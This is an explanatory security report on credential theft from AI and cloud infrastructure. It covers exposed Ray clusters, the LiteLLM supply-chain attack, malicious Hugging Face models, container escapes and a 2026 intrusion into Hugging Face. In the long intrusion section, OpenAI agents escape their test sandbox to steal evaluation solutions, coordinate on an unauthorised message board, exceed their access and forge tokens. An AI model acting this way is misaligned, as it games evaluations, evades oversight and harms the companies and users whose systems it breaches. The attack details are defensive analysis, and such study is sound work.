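Nearly all providers and security companies recommend roles over stored keys. Roles help a lot when an engineer accidentally publishes credentials in a notebook or a log, because a role's credentials stop working within hours. By contrast, Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) found that 30% of older-style AWS user accounts, which can hold permanent keys, had a key more than three years old, up from 20% in 2023. Anyone who copied such a key when it was new could still be using it.

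An intruder who stays on the machine can keep getting new credentials from the metadata service, just as the training job does, for as long as the intruder can reach it. Over a six-week run, malicious code in the job could collect all of the roughly 170 sets. If each set lasted one hour instead of six, there would be about a thousand, and the code could still collect them by requesting them more often.

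Expiry doesn't prevent the theft of the example company's model either, since that takes only two minutes, and overwriting a file takes no longer. According to Datadog, the Shai-Hulud family of malware looks for short-lived credentials in the metadata service as well as for keys in files. Stolen credentials work from anywhere unless the owner has restricted them to a particular network. Version 2's session token works only on the machine that requested it, but this is little protection once a thief has used the token to fetch the credentials.

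Temporary credentials therefore limit how long a copy works after it leaves the machine, but they do not remove an intruder who is still there. If a permanent key is stolen, the company can replace it, and the thief's copy stops working. A stolen role has no such key, and whoever asks next gets new credentials, so the company first has to remove the intruder or isolate the machine. Even then, the last set the intruder collected may work for up to six hours unless an administrator also blocks the credentials already issued.

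## How do attackers reach the credentials?

An attacker usually has to run a program on a node before collecting the node's credentials. Attackers have done this through services left open to the internet, malicious software packages, and models and datasets that contain code. If the program is confined to a container, the attacker can try to escape the container and reach credentials elsewhere on the node.

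### Ray clusters open to the internet

Ray distributes Python programs across many machines, and companies use it to train and serve models. Users can submit jobs through the network port of its dashboard, a web page for managing the cluster. Before version 2.52.0, Ray had no built-in way to check who was submitting a job, so anyone who could reach the dashboard could run any program on the cluster with the same access as the jobs already there. If the owner had left the dashboard open to the internet, an attacker only had to find it.

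In March 2024, the security company Oligo Security reported that attackers had been doing this for at least seven months, in a campaign it named ShadowRay. MITRE ATT&CK's *ShadowRay*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack methods, dates the campaign from September 2023 to March 2024. Many of the compromised clusters were mining cryptocurrency for the attackers, but they also held secrets. Oligo found private SSH keys, database passwords, cloud credentials, and keys for OpenAI, the payment company Stripe and the messaging service Slack. It also found Hugging Face tokens that let their holder overwrite existing models. On one cluster, the program that manages Ray had administrator rights over Kubernetes.

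Ray's job history showed that the attackers had copied password hashes, which are scrambled passwords that an attacker can try to guess on another computer. For most of the other secrets, Oligo showed only that they were on machines the attackers controlled. It described no case of somebody using a stolen Hugging Face token to replace a model. The owner of such a cluster should still assume that the attackers copied every secret a job could read, because copying a secret takes almost no effort and may leave no trace.

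The number of victims is also uncertain. Oligo mentioned thousands of compromised servers in one place and hundreds of compromised clusters in another. Both could be correct, since a cluster contains many servers, but Oligo didn't explain how the figures relate.

### Was Ray's missing login a flaw?

Researchers reported five problems in Ray in late 2023. Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray, fixed four of them but left the fifth, the lack of authentication, because Ray exists to run whatever code its users send it. In *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023), Anyscale wrote that the missing authentication was "not in our opinion a vulnerability, or even a bug". It argued that the security boundary lies outside the cluster, so customers must keep untrusted machines away from it. It also feared that a login would give customers false confidence. Anyscale accepted that others might reasonably disagree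 and promised to add authentication later.

Oligo objected that Ray's own deployment guides encouraged people to expose the dashboard on all of a machine's network interfaces. Experts Oligo spoke to hadn't heard of the problem. Many security scanners ignore disputed vulnerabilities, so a company could get a clean scan even though its cluster was open.

A login would have kept out the strangers who carried out these attacks, though it wouldn't protect a cluster from a malicious job submitted by a legitimate user. Anyscale's argument is reasonable for a cluster on a closed network, but its design will leave some customers exposed because not all of them will read the security instructions.

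Ray has since added the promised feature, and customers can choose to require a token from version 2.52.0 onwards, according to NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail*, the US government's record of the flaw. The record still marks the flaw as disputed. A later complaint called the new protection insecure because it was off by default. NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025) lists that complaint as rejected on the ground that it didn't identify a valid vulnerability under the vendor's own security model. Administrators must therefore turn on the token requirement as well as upgrade Ray.

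### ShadowRay 2.0 and its 230,000 servers

*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a different group's campaign against open Ray clusters. Oligo discovered the campaign in early November 2025, but it may have begun in September 2024. The attackers submitted a job to an open dashboard, then used Ray's scheduling to run their program on every machine in the cluster. At the example company, one open dashboard could therefore expose the credentials on all 16 training nodes.

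The attackers again mainly mined cryptocurrency, but they also took database credentials from the environment variables and configuration files of Ray jobs. One set gave full control of a live application's database. Lumelsky and Elbaz also found cloud credentials and other tokens on compromised machines, and found machines with access to AWS roles. One server was connected to a shared drive with a 240-gigabyte archive of source code, models and datasets.

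Lumelsky and Elbaz report that more than 230,000 Ray servers were reachable from the internet at the time. That figure is a poor guide to how many the attackers entered, because some were honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers, and Oligo confirmed only an unspecified portion as vulnerable or compromised. It is also unclear how much the number of exposed servers had grown. The article compares the 230,000 with "the few thousand" that Oligo saw in its first investigation, but one of its captions calls the increase tenfold, which would imply more than 20,000 at the start.

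Shutting down the attackers' accounts had little effect. On 5 November, GitLab removed the account they used to distribute their program, and by 10 November they had moved to GitHub. GitHub blocked them a week later, and they opened a new account within two hours. The clusters remained open throughout, so the attackers could keep returning.

### A worm that steals credentials instead of mining

Copying credentials from a GPU node takes little computing power, whereas mining cryptocurrency uses the processors heavily, which an attentive administrator may notice. SentinelLABS's *PCPJack* describes a worm (a program that spreads itself from machine to machine) that does no mining. SentinelLABS, the research team of the security company SentinelOne, found the worm on 28 April 2026. The team considers the lack of mining unusual for an attack on cloud machines and expects the operator to make money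 through fraud, spam, extortion or the sale of stolen access.

The PCPJack worm enters through known flaws in web software and through exposed services, including Ray, Docker, Kubernetes and two kinds of database. On each machine it collects configuration files, SSH keys, service-account tokens, cryptocurrency wallets and environment variables that look like secrets. It also requests the instance role's credentials from the metadata service. That request fails on machines that require version 2 of the service, although the worm's author could add the missing step.

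If the worm finds a service-account token, it uses the token to list the cluster's pods and tries to run its search inside each one. It can also read Kubernetes Secrets directly through the control interface if the account's permissions allow it, so a cluster that forbids pods from running commands in one another may still have its Secrets stolen.

A second set of tools on the same server searched for credentials to more than 30 services, including OpenAI and Anthropic. SentinelLABS doesn't list Hugging Face tokens among the targets, but the worm would probably collect many of them anyway because they are often stored in environment variables. SentinelLABS doesn't say how many victims there were.

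The worm also removes the tools of a rival group, TeamPCP, from the machines it enters, and reports back whether it succeeded. A miner's disappearance from a compromised node may therefore be a sign of a new infection. SentinelLABS suspects that a former member of TeamPCP wrote the worm but has no evidence to confirm this.

### From an open notebook to a database

Like Ray, notebooks can expose a machine because they exist to run their users' code. *AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026) describes an intrusion that Sysdig observed on 10 May 2026. The victim was running marimo, a Python notebook program, on a machine exposed to the internet. A flaw in marimo, fixed in version 0.23.0, let anyone who could reach the machine open a command line on it with a single request.

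The attacker began searching for credentials 30 seconds after connecting and found two sets for the victim's AWS account. The attacker used one set to open AWS Secrets Manager, a service for storing secrets, and retrieve an SSH key. The attacker then used the key to access another server, and a password file there to reach an internal database. Copying the database's contents took less than two minutes.

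One victim kept an SSH key in a proper secret store, but anyone with the credentials on its notebook machine could open the store. Moving a secret off a node helps only if an attacker can't use the credentials left there to retrieve it.

Clark says the attack took under an hour, but the times in the article add up to almost 69 minutes. About 62 of those minutes passed between the start of the search and the first use of the stolen credentials. The attacker then reached and copied the database in less than six minutes. An automatic alert during the first hour could have given the victim time to cancel the keys, but an alert at their first use would have left almost no time.

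Clark also concludes that an AI agent chose the commands during the attack. The evidence includes a note in Chinese among the commands, meaning roughly "see what else we can do", output arranged for another program to read, and database table names that the attacker seems to have guessed. This is plausible, but Clark infers it from the commands and never saw the agent itself. The article shows how quickly one exposed notebook can lead to other systems. It doesn't identify the victim or mention GPUs, so it doesn't show how often this happens on training machines.

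### Malicious packages

In a supply-chain attack, the attacker reaches victims through something they trust and load. A company can therefore install an attacker's program itself, even if it has closed every dashboard and notebook to the internet. Python programmers usually get libraries from PyPI, a public index where anyone can publish a package, and the installer also fetches any other packages those libraries need. Installing or loading a package can run its code.

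An early case in machine learning involved PyTorch, a framework whose developers publish an unfinished version every night for people who want new features early. In December 2022, this nightly version required a component that the developers kept on their own server. An attacker uploaded a package with the same name to PyPI, and pip installed the public copy instead. People who installed the nightly version on Linux with pip between 25 and 30 December received the attacker's package.

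The package collected environment variables, SSH keys and up to 1,000 files from the home directory. It was downloaded more than 2,300 times, according to news reports. A person who claimed responsibility called the attack security research and said they had deleted the stolen data, which outsiders couldn't verify. PyTorch's developers renamed the component and reserved its name on PyPI. The attack didn't affect PyTorch's stable releases, but teams still use nightly versions for serious work, as Lablup's cluster did in 2025.

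### How LiteLLM became malicious

The attack on LiteLLM in March 2026 was much larger. LiteLLM is a Python library and server that lets programs use hosted models from many providers, so training jobs that use hosted models may depend on it. It had more than 95 million downloads a month, according to Mozilla.ai's *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*.

The attackers, TeamPCP, first compromised Trivy, a tool that searches software for security problems. LiteLLM's build system installed Trivy automatically. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, thinks the attackers probably used Trivy to steal the credentials that LiteLLM's developers use to publish on PyPI. On 24 March, the attackers released two malicious versions of LiteLLM. These searched the shell history and collected SSH keys, cloud credentials, Kubernetes Secrets, API keys and database passwords, which they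 sent to the attackers' server.

A victim didn't have to use LiteLLM or know it was installed. One of the malicious versions added a file that Python runs whenever it starts, so any Python program could trigger the theft. SOCRadar, a threat-intelligence company, notes that other packages could install LiteLLM as a dependency, including MLflow, a common experiment tracker. A training image built that day could therefore have included the malicious version just because it used MLflow.

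The malicious versions were on PyPI for about 40 minutes. If LiteLLM's downloads were spread evenly over the month, about 88,000 would have occurred in that time, though many would have been of older, harmless versions. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* notes that Google investigated one of its own affected tools and found a window of more than six hours. A company that keeps its own copies of PyPI packages could have continued installing a malicious version for even longer.

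### From 40 minutes to five days

In August 2026, researchers published analyses of data the attackers had collected, which indicated that the attack had lasted longer than previously known. According to SOCRadar, the 40 minutes were the last stage of a five-day collection that started with the Trivy compromise. Corgea (2026), which sells code-security software, dates the collection to 19 to 24 March. LiteLLM itself wasn't malicious for all five days, but a company that used Trivy in its builds during that period may have lost secrets without ever installing LiteLLM. Checking only LiteLLM versions would miss that theft.

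The security company Hudson Rock examined a 153-gigabyte archive containing 433,909 files. According to eSecurity Planet, the files included 118,829 dumps, or sets of captured data, from build machines. Hudson Rock tied these dumps to 2,488 business domains, an average of about 48 per domain. One company may appear many times because build systems often start a fresh machine for each task.

Other firms reported different totals. StepSecurity counted 78,330 secrets across 2,186 organisations, according to Corgea. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) reports that CloudSEK estimated the attack had affected more than 2,500 organisations and over 430,000 build pipelines, the automated sequences that test and package software. Somebody probably mistook files for pipelines, because the pipeline figure is almost the same as the number of files in Hudson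 Rock's archive, and only 27% of those files were dumps from build machines.

CloudSEK describes these figures as reconstructed exposure that needs independent checking, so they are not confirmed victim counts. The CyberSec Guru's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* points out that researchers assigned files to companies based on the files' contents, and that a captured credential doesn't prove anyone later used it. A supplier's build machine might also hold a customer's name, which could put the customer on the list.

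The dumps that Hudson Rock tied to companies came from build machines, so the case is better evidence of how the method works than of how much GPU nodes lost. A package that reads files and environment variables works just as well in a training job, which may hold keys to more valuable data. But nobody has published a count of GPU nodes affected by the LiteLLM attack, and one can't be derived from the build-machine figures.

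Attackers can use a leaked credential long after the malicious package is gone if nobody revokes it. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) describes a later attack, reported in October, in which an unrevoked LiteLLM master key let attackers steal GitHub tokens. The attackers then started a new supply-chain attack by publishing another malicious package on PyPI, which stole credentials and installed a backdoor.

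### Why a model file can run code

Much of a model file is a long list of numbers, but some formats can also contain instructions. Pickle, the format in which Wiz hid its code at Hugging Face, stores the steps Python needs to rebuild an object. Most steps create something harmless, such as a list or a number. But some objects can be rebuilt only by calling a function, so a pickle file can also name a function and the inputs to give it. A malicious file names a function that starts the attacker's program, and Python calls that function while loading the file, before anyone can inspect or query the model.

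Since version 2.6, PyTorch has by default accepted only a short list of harmless functions when it loads such a file. Another format, safetensors, avoids the problem by storing only the numbers and a description of how they are arranged.

A safe weights file doesn't make the whole model safe, because model artefacts include any file needed to run the model. Some models have a design that Hugging Face's Transformers library doesn't support, so their publishers include Python code for it. Transformers runs this code only if the user switches on the trust_remote_code setting. Users have a strong reason to do so, because the model won't work without it.

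*Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) describes three flaws in Diffusers, a Hugging Face library used mainly for image-generating models. The flaws let a malicious model run code on any machine that loaded it, despite the library's safeguard against this.

Language models usually also come with a chat template, a small program that arranges a conversation in the form the model expects. The Transformers library runs templates in a sandbox, but some inference servers don't. Datasets can carry similar risks. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported that a malicious dataset was part of the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face.

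### The models that JFrog found

On 24 November 2026, the software-security company JFrog found models on Hugging Face built to steal credentials from machines that run AI. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises JFrog's post, *The Agent That Robbed Itself*. The first model was presented as a tuned version of Meta's small Llama 3.2 model. It used all three methods: Python code for users who had enabled trust_remote_code, two malicious pickle files, and a chat template designed to escape its sandbox.

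When somebody loaded the model, its code would collect the service-account token and the environment variables of the container's main process, and check which GPUs the machine had. It would then upload this to the attacker's Hugging Face repository, using a write token stored in the code. A firewall that allows all traffic to Hugging Face so that jobs can download models would also let the stolen secrets out.

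JFrog was highly confident that an AI agent had built the model, because fourteen seconds after the upload, the code ran on the agent's own machine, stole its API key and database password, and published them. JFrog couldn't identify the person directing the agent.

Five hours later, the same account published a second model under a new name. It contained no weights, so Hugging Face's scanner had no pickle file to flag, and the site displayed no warning. The code searched for folders and settings that suggest its author was targeting one particular model-serving platform. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day. JFrog found no stolen data from a real victim, so the case demonstrates only an attempt to steal from inference machines.

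### How common are malicious models?

Malicious models appear to be very rare. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, which found five malicious ones, or about one in 650,000. People had downloaded them 2,428 times, but a download doesn't prove an infection, despite the word "victims" in the title. The main campaign hid a Windows program at the end of the model file and later altered the chat template so that the model would print a command for unpacking the program, but the user still had to run that command.

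The true rate is probably higher than one in 650,000, because a scan like this misses models that Hugging Face has already removed and tricks that the scanner doesn't recognise. In 2024, JFrog found about 100 suspicious models but considered only 10 "truly malicious", according to HITB (2024). Most of the others seemed to be harmless demonstrations by researchers or curious users.

Popular models can also be malicious. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a fake copy of an OpenAI model that reached Hugging Face's trending list in May 2026 and showed more than 200,000 downloads before the site removed it. The malware stole credentials from Windows computers, so it posed little direct threat to GPU nodes, nearly all of which run Linux. But a researcher who tried the model on a Windows laptop could have lost a token that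 also worked on the company's cluster.

The example company can reduce its risk considerably by loading only a few models from publishers it has checked. A service that loads models chosen by its customers can't do this and has to expect that some will be malicious.

### Escaping from a container

Malicious code from a package or a model usually starts inside a container, where it can read only the secrets available to that container. It has to escape the container to reach the secrets of other jobs on the same node. Most nodes with NVIDIA chips have an additional weak point, the NVIDIA Container Toolkit. A container can't normally use the GPU by itself, so the toolkit connects the GPU and its driver to each container as the container starts. It does this with administrator rights on the node, while handling files and settings from an image that an attacker may have prepared.

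Wiz found several serious flaws in this process. The first, from 2024, let a malicious image access the node's file system. NVIDIA released a fix that September and, after Wiz found a way around it, a second fix in February 2025. In July 2025, Wiz disclosed a separate flaw that let a short image definition run code with administrator rights on the node. NVIDIA fixed this flaw too, and rated both it and the 2024 flaw as critical.

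The attacker needed to start a container from a malicious image on a node with a vulnerable version of the toolkit. The flaws took effect while the container was starting, so a malicious Python package inside an ordinary training job would not have been enough by itself. The danger was greatest for cloud services that let customers run their own images on shared machines, because a customer could have escaped the container and read other customers' models, data and credentials. At the example company, an attacker would first have needed permission to start new jobs or a way to replace an image in the registry.

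Wiz estimated in both 2024 and 2025 that more than a third of cloud environments had a vulnerable version of the NVIDIA Container Toolkit. An environment counts if even one of its machines has such a version, so the share of GPU nodes that attackers could have taken over may be smaller. NVIDIA said the 2024 flaw didn't affect a newer method of connecting GPUs to containers. Wiz disclosed the flaws as research findings and didn't describe any real victims.

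Attackers often don't need such a flaw. PCPJack tries to start a new container with the node's entire disk attached, which Kubernetes and Docker permit if an administrator has granted broad enough rights. Updating the toolkit doesn't prevent this, so the administrator also has to stop ordinary jobs from starting privileged containers or attaching the node's disk.

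## What happened at Hugging Face in July 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents (language models that can run commands and act on the results) used two flaws in Hugging Face's software to break into its production systems. After that, they advanced mostly by finding credentials and using them as a legitimate program would. Hugging Face and the company that ran the agents have both published detailed accounts, so the steps are much easier to follow than in the attacks on Ray clusters or LiteLLM.

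### Who was behind it

The agents ran on OpenAI models. OpenAI was testing how well the models could exploit security flaws and had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents escaped their isolated test environment and reached the internet. Hugging Face believes they were trying to cheat by stealing the test's solutions from its servers, according to the summary reprinted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

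OpenAI attributes most of the intrusion to an unreleased research model and a smaller part to its GPT-5.6 Sol model. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI's agents coordinated the attack through an unauthorised shared message board. The agents posted credentials there, so a secret that one agent found became available to the others.

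When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it didn't know whose models were responsible. Four days later, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored on an outside service, and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, which suggested that both companies were investigating the same attack.

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) followed on 27 July. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the actions the agents took between 9 and 13 July. The agents spent roughly two and a half of those days inside its systems, according to *Every credential was a read* (2026), an analysis by Delinea, which sells credential management software.

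### What the worker's environment gave away

The agents began with credentials that other people had leaked. On 10 July, one agent found 14 Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset, confirmed that the accounts had write access to the hub, which is enough to upload a dataset, and posted the tokens on the message board.

Hugging Face processes uploaded datasets automatically so that people can view and search them. The machines that do this, called workers, follow a configuration file in each dataset that specifies where the data is. On 11 July, an agent published a dataset whose configuration file pointed to files on the worker itself. The worker read these files and returned their contents as if they were part of the dataset.

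To guard against malicious locations, Hugging Face's software accepted only approved web addresses, and it had rejected the agents' earlier attempts to make a worker contact the metadata service. But the worker could open a local file without a web address, so this check didn't apply.

One of the files held the environment variables of the worker's pod, including AWS keys and the password to an internal database. The agents hadn't yet run any code on the worker. They read the secrets by tricking the worker's own program, which had access to the file, into opening it. OpenAI reports that an agent later confirmed that a pair of storage keys taken from a worker was valid and identified the bucket they belonged to.

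The database password had no expiry date. At 19:59 UTC on 11 July, the agents used it to log in to the internal database that supports the dataset service. Hugging Face's logs show no changes to the database and no bulk copying, according to Delinea.

### From a pod to eleven nodes

Another flaw in the same dataset-loading software let a dataset run code in a worker's pod. The agents eventually ran code on 41 workers, according to OpenAI. They returned much of the output through datasets on Hugging Face. The malicious models that JFrog found in November were designed to return output in a similar way.

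At 10:10 on 11 July, the agents read the worker's service-account token and began contacting the cluster's control interface. The pod could also reach the metadata service, so they collected the node role's temporary credentials and identified themselves to the cluster as the node.

The node's identity didn't give the agents control of the cluster. When one agent used it to request Kubernetes Secrets and wider lists of what was running, the cluster denied the requests. But a node can obtain service-account tokens for its pods, as Trinh and Nguyen had already found. The agents requested tokens for the storage driver, a program that connects pods to storage. The cluster issued tokens that lasted 24 hours and gave the agents far more power than the worker's own token.

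Hugging Face had allowed the storage driver's account to create pods anywhere in the cluster, and no rule blocked pods with full access to a node. The agents created such a pod and had administrator rights on the node by 19:53, according to Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026). They spread to 11 nodes with programs that restarted after removal, so deleting the pods alone wouldn't have stopped them.

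Excessive permissions helped the agents more than Delinea's account of the intrusion suggests. Delinea divides the intrusion into twelve steps and calls ten of them credential reads. But trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* (2026) points out that the agents got administrator rights on the node by using a permission that Hugging Face had given the storage driver. Hiding the environment variables wouldn't have removed that permission.

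### One object with 136 keys

At 20:23, half an hour after taking over the node, the agents read a single Kubernetes Secret that held 136 production keys. In a passage quoted by Delinea, Hugging Face wrote that everything that followed, on that day and the next, "descends from" this step.

An administrator can let a program read one Secret and not another, but can't limit it to one key within a Secret. A program that needs one of the 136 keys therefore has access to all of them. Such a collection can build up without planning, and Everywan describes how a team might start with three keys and have 136 three years later. It argues that the damage from a stolen credential depends on the other credentials stored beside it.

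Encrypting the stored keys wouldn't have helped. Current versions of Amazon's managed Kubernetes service encrypt Secrets by default, as trackr.live explains, but decrypt them for anyone with permission to read them. The encryption protects against disk theft. The agents requested the Secret using an identity with read permission, so the cluster returned the keys decrypted.

Two of the 136 keys gave the agents most of their further access. One was for Tailscale, which companies use to connect their machines in a private network. Anyone with this key could use it repeatedly to add machines to Hugging Face's network. Hugging Face had created it for its automated build system, so machines added with it could reach the internal build network. The agents first used it at 21:23 to enrol a node they had taken over. They made 181 enrolments in total, many for short-lived environments they controlled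 outside Hugging Face.

Tailscale says the agents exploited no flaw in its product and that Hugging Face didn't need a long-lived key for this purpose. It proposes workload identity instead, in which each job proves its identity and receives its own short-lived credentials. Tailscale also sells products that it says would have helped, but its criticism of the key is fair, because a build machine that may need to join the network many times doesn't need the same long-lived key each time.

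The other important key belonged to an internal connector, a service that gave access to Hugging Face's Kubernetes clusters. Hugging Face had used this one key for many clusters, with full administrator rights on each. The agents used it at 22:43, about twelve and a half hours after they read the worker's service-account token. By Hugging Face's account, they became administrators of two clusters within one second.

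A separate credential for each cluster would have limited this, but only if Hugging Face had also stored the credentials separately. If it had put them all in the same Secret, the agents would still have collected them all at 20:23.

### Why a signing key is worse to lose than a token

The agents also found a signing key among the cluster's secrets. Hugging Face used it to issue identity tokens, which identify who is making a request to a service. The issuer signs each token with a private key, and the service checks the signature with the matching public key. The service usually doesn't verify with the issuer that it created the token, so anyone with the private key can make tokens that pass the check.

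A thief who steals the service-account token of an inference pod at the example company can act as that pod until the token expires. If the thief instead steals the key that signs all such tokens, they can create a token for the pod that writes checkpoints, or for an administrator, and choose when it expires. They can also replace it when it expires without returning to the company's systems.

Stolen signing keys are also hard to detect. A forged token doesn't appear in a company's records of the tokens it has issued, because the thief made it elsewhere. Restricting each token to one service can stop a thief from using a stolen token at a different service, but it doesn't help much against a thief with the signing key, who can write the right service's name into a new token. A service can still reject a forged token if it checks for itself what the named user may do, or limits how long tokens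 may last.

In OpenAI's own systems, a stolen signing key still worked after the original attack. On 19 July, agents using another unreleased OpenAI model found the key in readable storage, where earlier agents had left it after stealing it. They used it to create a new administrator token, which OpenAI's package server accepted. They didn't need any program left running from the earlier attack.

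The remedy is to replace the key and make every service stop trusting the old one. This can take time because services keep a copy of the public key, and some refresh it only every few hours, according to trackr.live. Until a service drops the old key, it will accept forged tokens that haven't expired.

A company can make its private key harder to steal by keeping it in a separate signing service that never releases it. Programs then send their tokens to the service to be signed. trackr.live warns that an intruder who takes over a program that is allowed to have anything signed can still get forged tokens from the service. The service should therefore check whom each token is for and how long it will be valid.

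### What the agents reached

Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with public models, datasets or Spaces, which are applications that users host on the site. Its published packages and container images also matched the expected versions. It says the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently connected to the test and to a related one called CyberGym. The agents also read records of search queries from the dataset service.

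The attackers got into only one database, using the static password. Intelliway says they spent more than seven hours on 12 July trying to reach others with AWS credentials. They never reached the hub's main database, which accepted connections only from approved addresses on a private network.

Narrow permissions prevented more damage. According to Delinea, the node's role blocked every attempt to change Hugging Face's cloud resources, and the cloud provider refused 84 operations involving stored credentials and encryption keys. The agents had also sent their destructive requests in a mode that only checks whether a request would be allowed. They were looking for test solutions, so the harm they caused doesn't show how much harm a thief could have done with the same keys.

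### Where the two companies' accounts differ

Hugging Face says the agents controlled two clusters as administrators and reached most of the others that accepted the same connector credential. OpenAI's summary reports administrator-level access to one cluster and the creation of a pod with full access to a node in another. The same summary also describes administrator and node-level access "across multiple Hugging Face clusters". Hugging Face may be counting the clusters where the credential worked, and OpenAI may be counting only what it could show the agents did there. A defender should use the higher number, because a stolen administrator credential puts a cluster at risk even if the thief changes nothing.

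The accounts also differ on the forged tokens. Delinea, drawing on Hugging Face's account, says the agents used them only to read their own private datasets. OpenAI says an agent used one to download a 731-megabyte private CyberGym file from a user's account. That file may belong to one of the five datasets that Hugging Face counts, so Hugging Face and OpenAI could both be right about how much customer content the agents took. But if OpenAI is right about the token, the agents used the stolen signing key to take another user's data.

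The companies agree that the agents got write access to some internal code repositories and that no malicious change reached a released product. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised changes or branches. OpenAI says its agents downloaded four private repositories, modified one, and triggered an automated job that contacted an outside address. Someone then deleted the branch with the change. The review may have described only what remained after the deletion, but "no unauthorised changes" would still be misleading.

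OpenAI and Hugging Face both have reasons to present the damage as limited. OpenAI had records from its own test systems, and Hugging Face had its platform logs and the records it recovered from a machine the agents had used. METR's investigation is independent, but it examined how the agents behaved and worked together, so it can't settle every question about Hugging Face's clusters.

### What Hugging Face changed

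By 16 July, Hugging Face had fixed the flaws in its dataset processing, rebuilt the compromised nodes, and replaced the credentials it knew were affected. It had also tightened the rules on which pods its clusters accept, which should prevent a repeat of the attack through the storage driver. It advised all users to replace their access tokens as a precaution.

Hugging Face later blocked every pod's access to the metadata service and moved more jobs to workload identity. It shut down the shared connector to rebuild it, and wiped and rebuilt one core cluster. It also replaced all the credentials its infrastructure used, including those on clusters the agents had never entered, because it couldn't prove which systems the stolen keys had reached. Delinea considers this replacement the most expensive part of the recovery.

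Delinea considers blocking the metadata service the most useful single change. It would have stopped the agents from impersonating the node, and Wiz had recommended it to Hugging Face after a similar attack in 2024. But OpenAI says an agent used a worker's service-account token to read the connector's credential. If that was the worker's original token, rather than one obtained through the node, the agents could have reached the connector without the metadata service. Blocking the service also wouldn't have protected the database password in the environment variables.

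### Ordinary flaws at unusual speed

Hugging Face concluded, in a statement quoted by noze, that "Machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders." Hatagale's *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* lists the weaknesses as unsafe dataset processing, exposed cloud metadata, overly broad access and long-lived credentials. In his view, the change was in the volume of attempts.

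In 2024, Wiz's researchers took a route similar to that of the July 2026 agents, but without an autonomous agent directing the work. The 2026 agents went further and tried far more things. Hugging Face recovered 7,677 of their actions from 11 July alone, an average of one every 11 seconds. Most attempts did not advance the attack. By Delinea's count, only 271 of the roughly 17,600 actions belonged to the phases that reached the internal systems.

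Delinea argues that the agents could discover with little effort which small weaknesses could be combined, so speed is only part of the explanation. One team may accept that a pod can reach the metadata service, and another that a storage driver can create pods, because neither seems serious alone. An attacker that can keep trying after thousands of failures is much more likely to find that the two together lead to administrator rights on a node.

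### What carries over to GPU nodes

The workers in this case prepared datasets for viewing and search. They didn't train models or run inference, so the intrusion doesn't show how often attackers get into GPU nodes or what they find there.

The entry point was also specific to Hugging Face, which automatically opens datasets from strangers. The example company chooses its own training data, so an outsider would first have to get a malicious dataset past its staff. A company that fine-tunes models on files its customers upload is much more like Hugging Face in this respect.

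Once an intruder is inside a Kubernetes cluster, a GPU node differs little from a data-processing worker, since both can have the same service-account tokens, metadata service and storage driver. GPU nodes need fast access to datasets and checkpoints, so administrators have good reason to run storage drivers on them and should check what those drivers' accounts can do. A flaw that lets an outsider read local files on the example company's inference server could expose its Hugging Face token and any storage keys in the environment variables, even if the outsider never runs a program there.

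Network keys may be common on GPU nodes too. A company that rents GPUs from several providers needs some way to connect them, and a permanent key on each node is an easy one. Tailscale says virtually every AI company uses its product, though this is the vendor's own estimate.

The example company has one cluster, so it may have no shared connector to steal. But it could create the same problem by keeping its registry login, storage keys and tracker key in one Secret that every training job can read.

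## What can be done with write access to a model bucket?

A thief with write access to a model bucket can change what other machines load from it. At the example company, training jobs save finished models to the bucket from which the 40 inference nodes load the newest version. Suppose a malicious package in a training job copies the job's storage credentials and uses them to overwrite that version. Each inference node will keep running the clean model it has in memory until it restarts, whether after a crash or for an update, and will then load the thief's file. An update that restarts all 40 nodes would put the file on all of them.

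The thief doesn't need access to the inference nodes. Even nodes with read-only roles, no open ports and fully updated software will load whatever is in the bucket. The altered file stays there until somebody replaces it, so a company that has removed an intruder and replaced its keys still has to check its models.

*Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) describes how KServe, a widely used system for serving models on Kubernetes, delivers a model from a bucket. Each time a pod starts, a helper program downloads the model and passes it to the server without verifying it. Administrators can have the cluster check container image signatures, but that check happens before the pod starts, and so before the helper downloads the model.

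Depending on which files they change, the thief can run a program on other machines or plant a backdoor in a model. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a trigger, such as a particular word.

| What the thief changes | Who it affects | What the thief can gain | How visible it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files that run code when loaded | Every machine that loads the model | A program on that machine, with access to its credentials and its customers' requests | Scanners recognise many such files, and the code may make unusual network connections |
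| Configuration, tokenizer and template files | The model's users, and systems that act on its output | Hidden instructions, altered links or commands | Easy to see in a comparison with the original |
| Weights | Everyone who uses the model, or only those whose input contains the trigger | Chosen outputs under chosen conditions | Very hard to see by inspection, and ordinary tests may miss it |
| Training data | Users of every model that the company later trains on it | A backdoor that the company builds into its own model | Hard to find in a large dataset |

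### Files that run code

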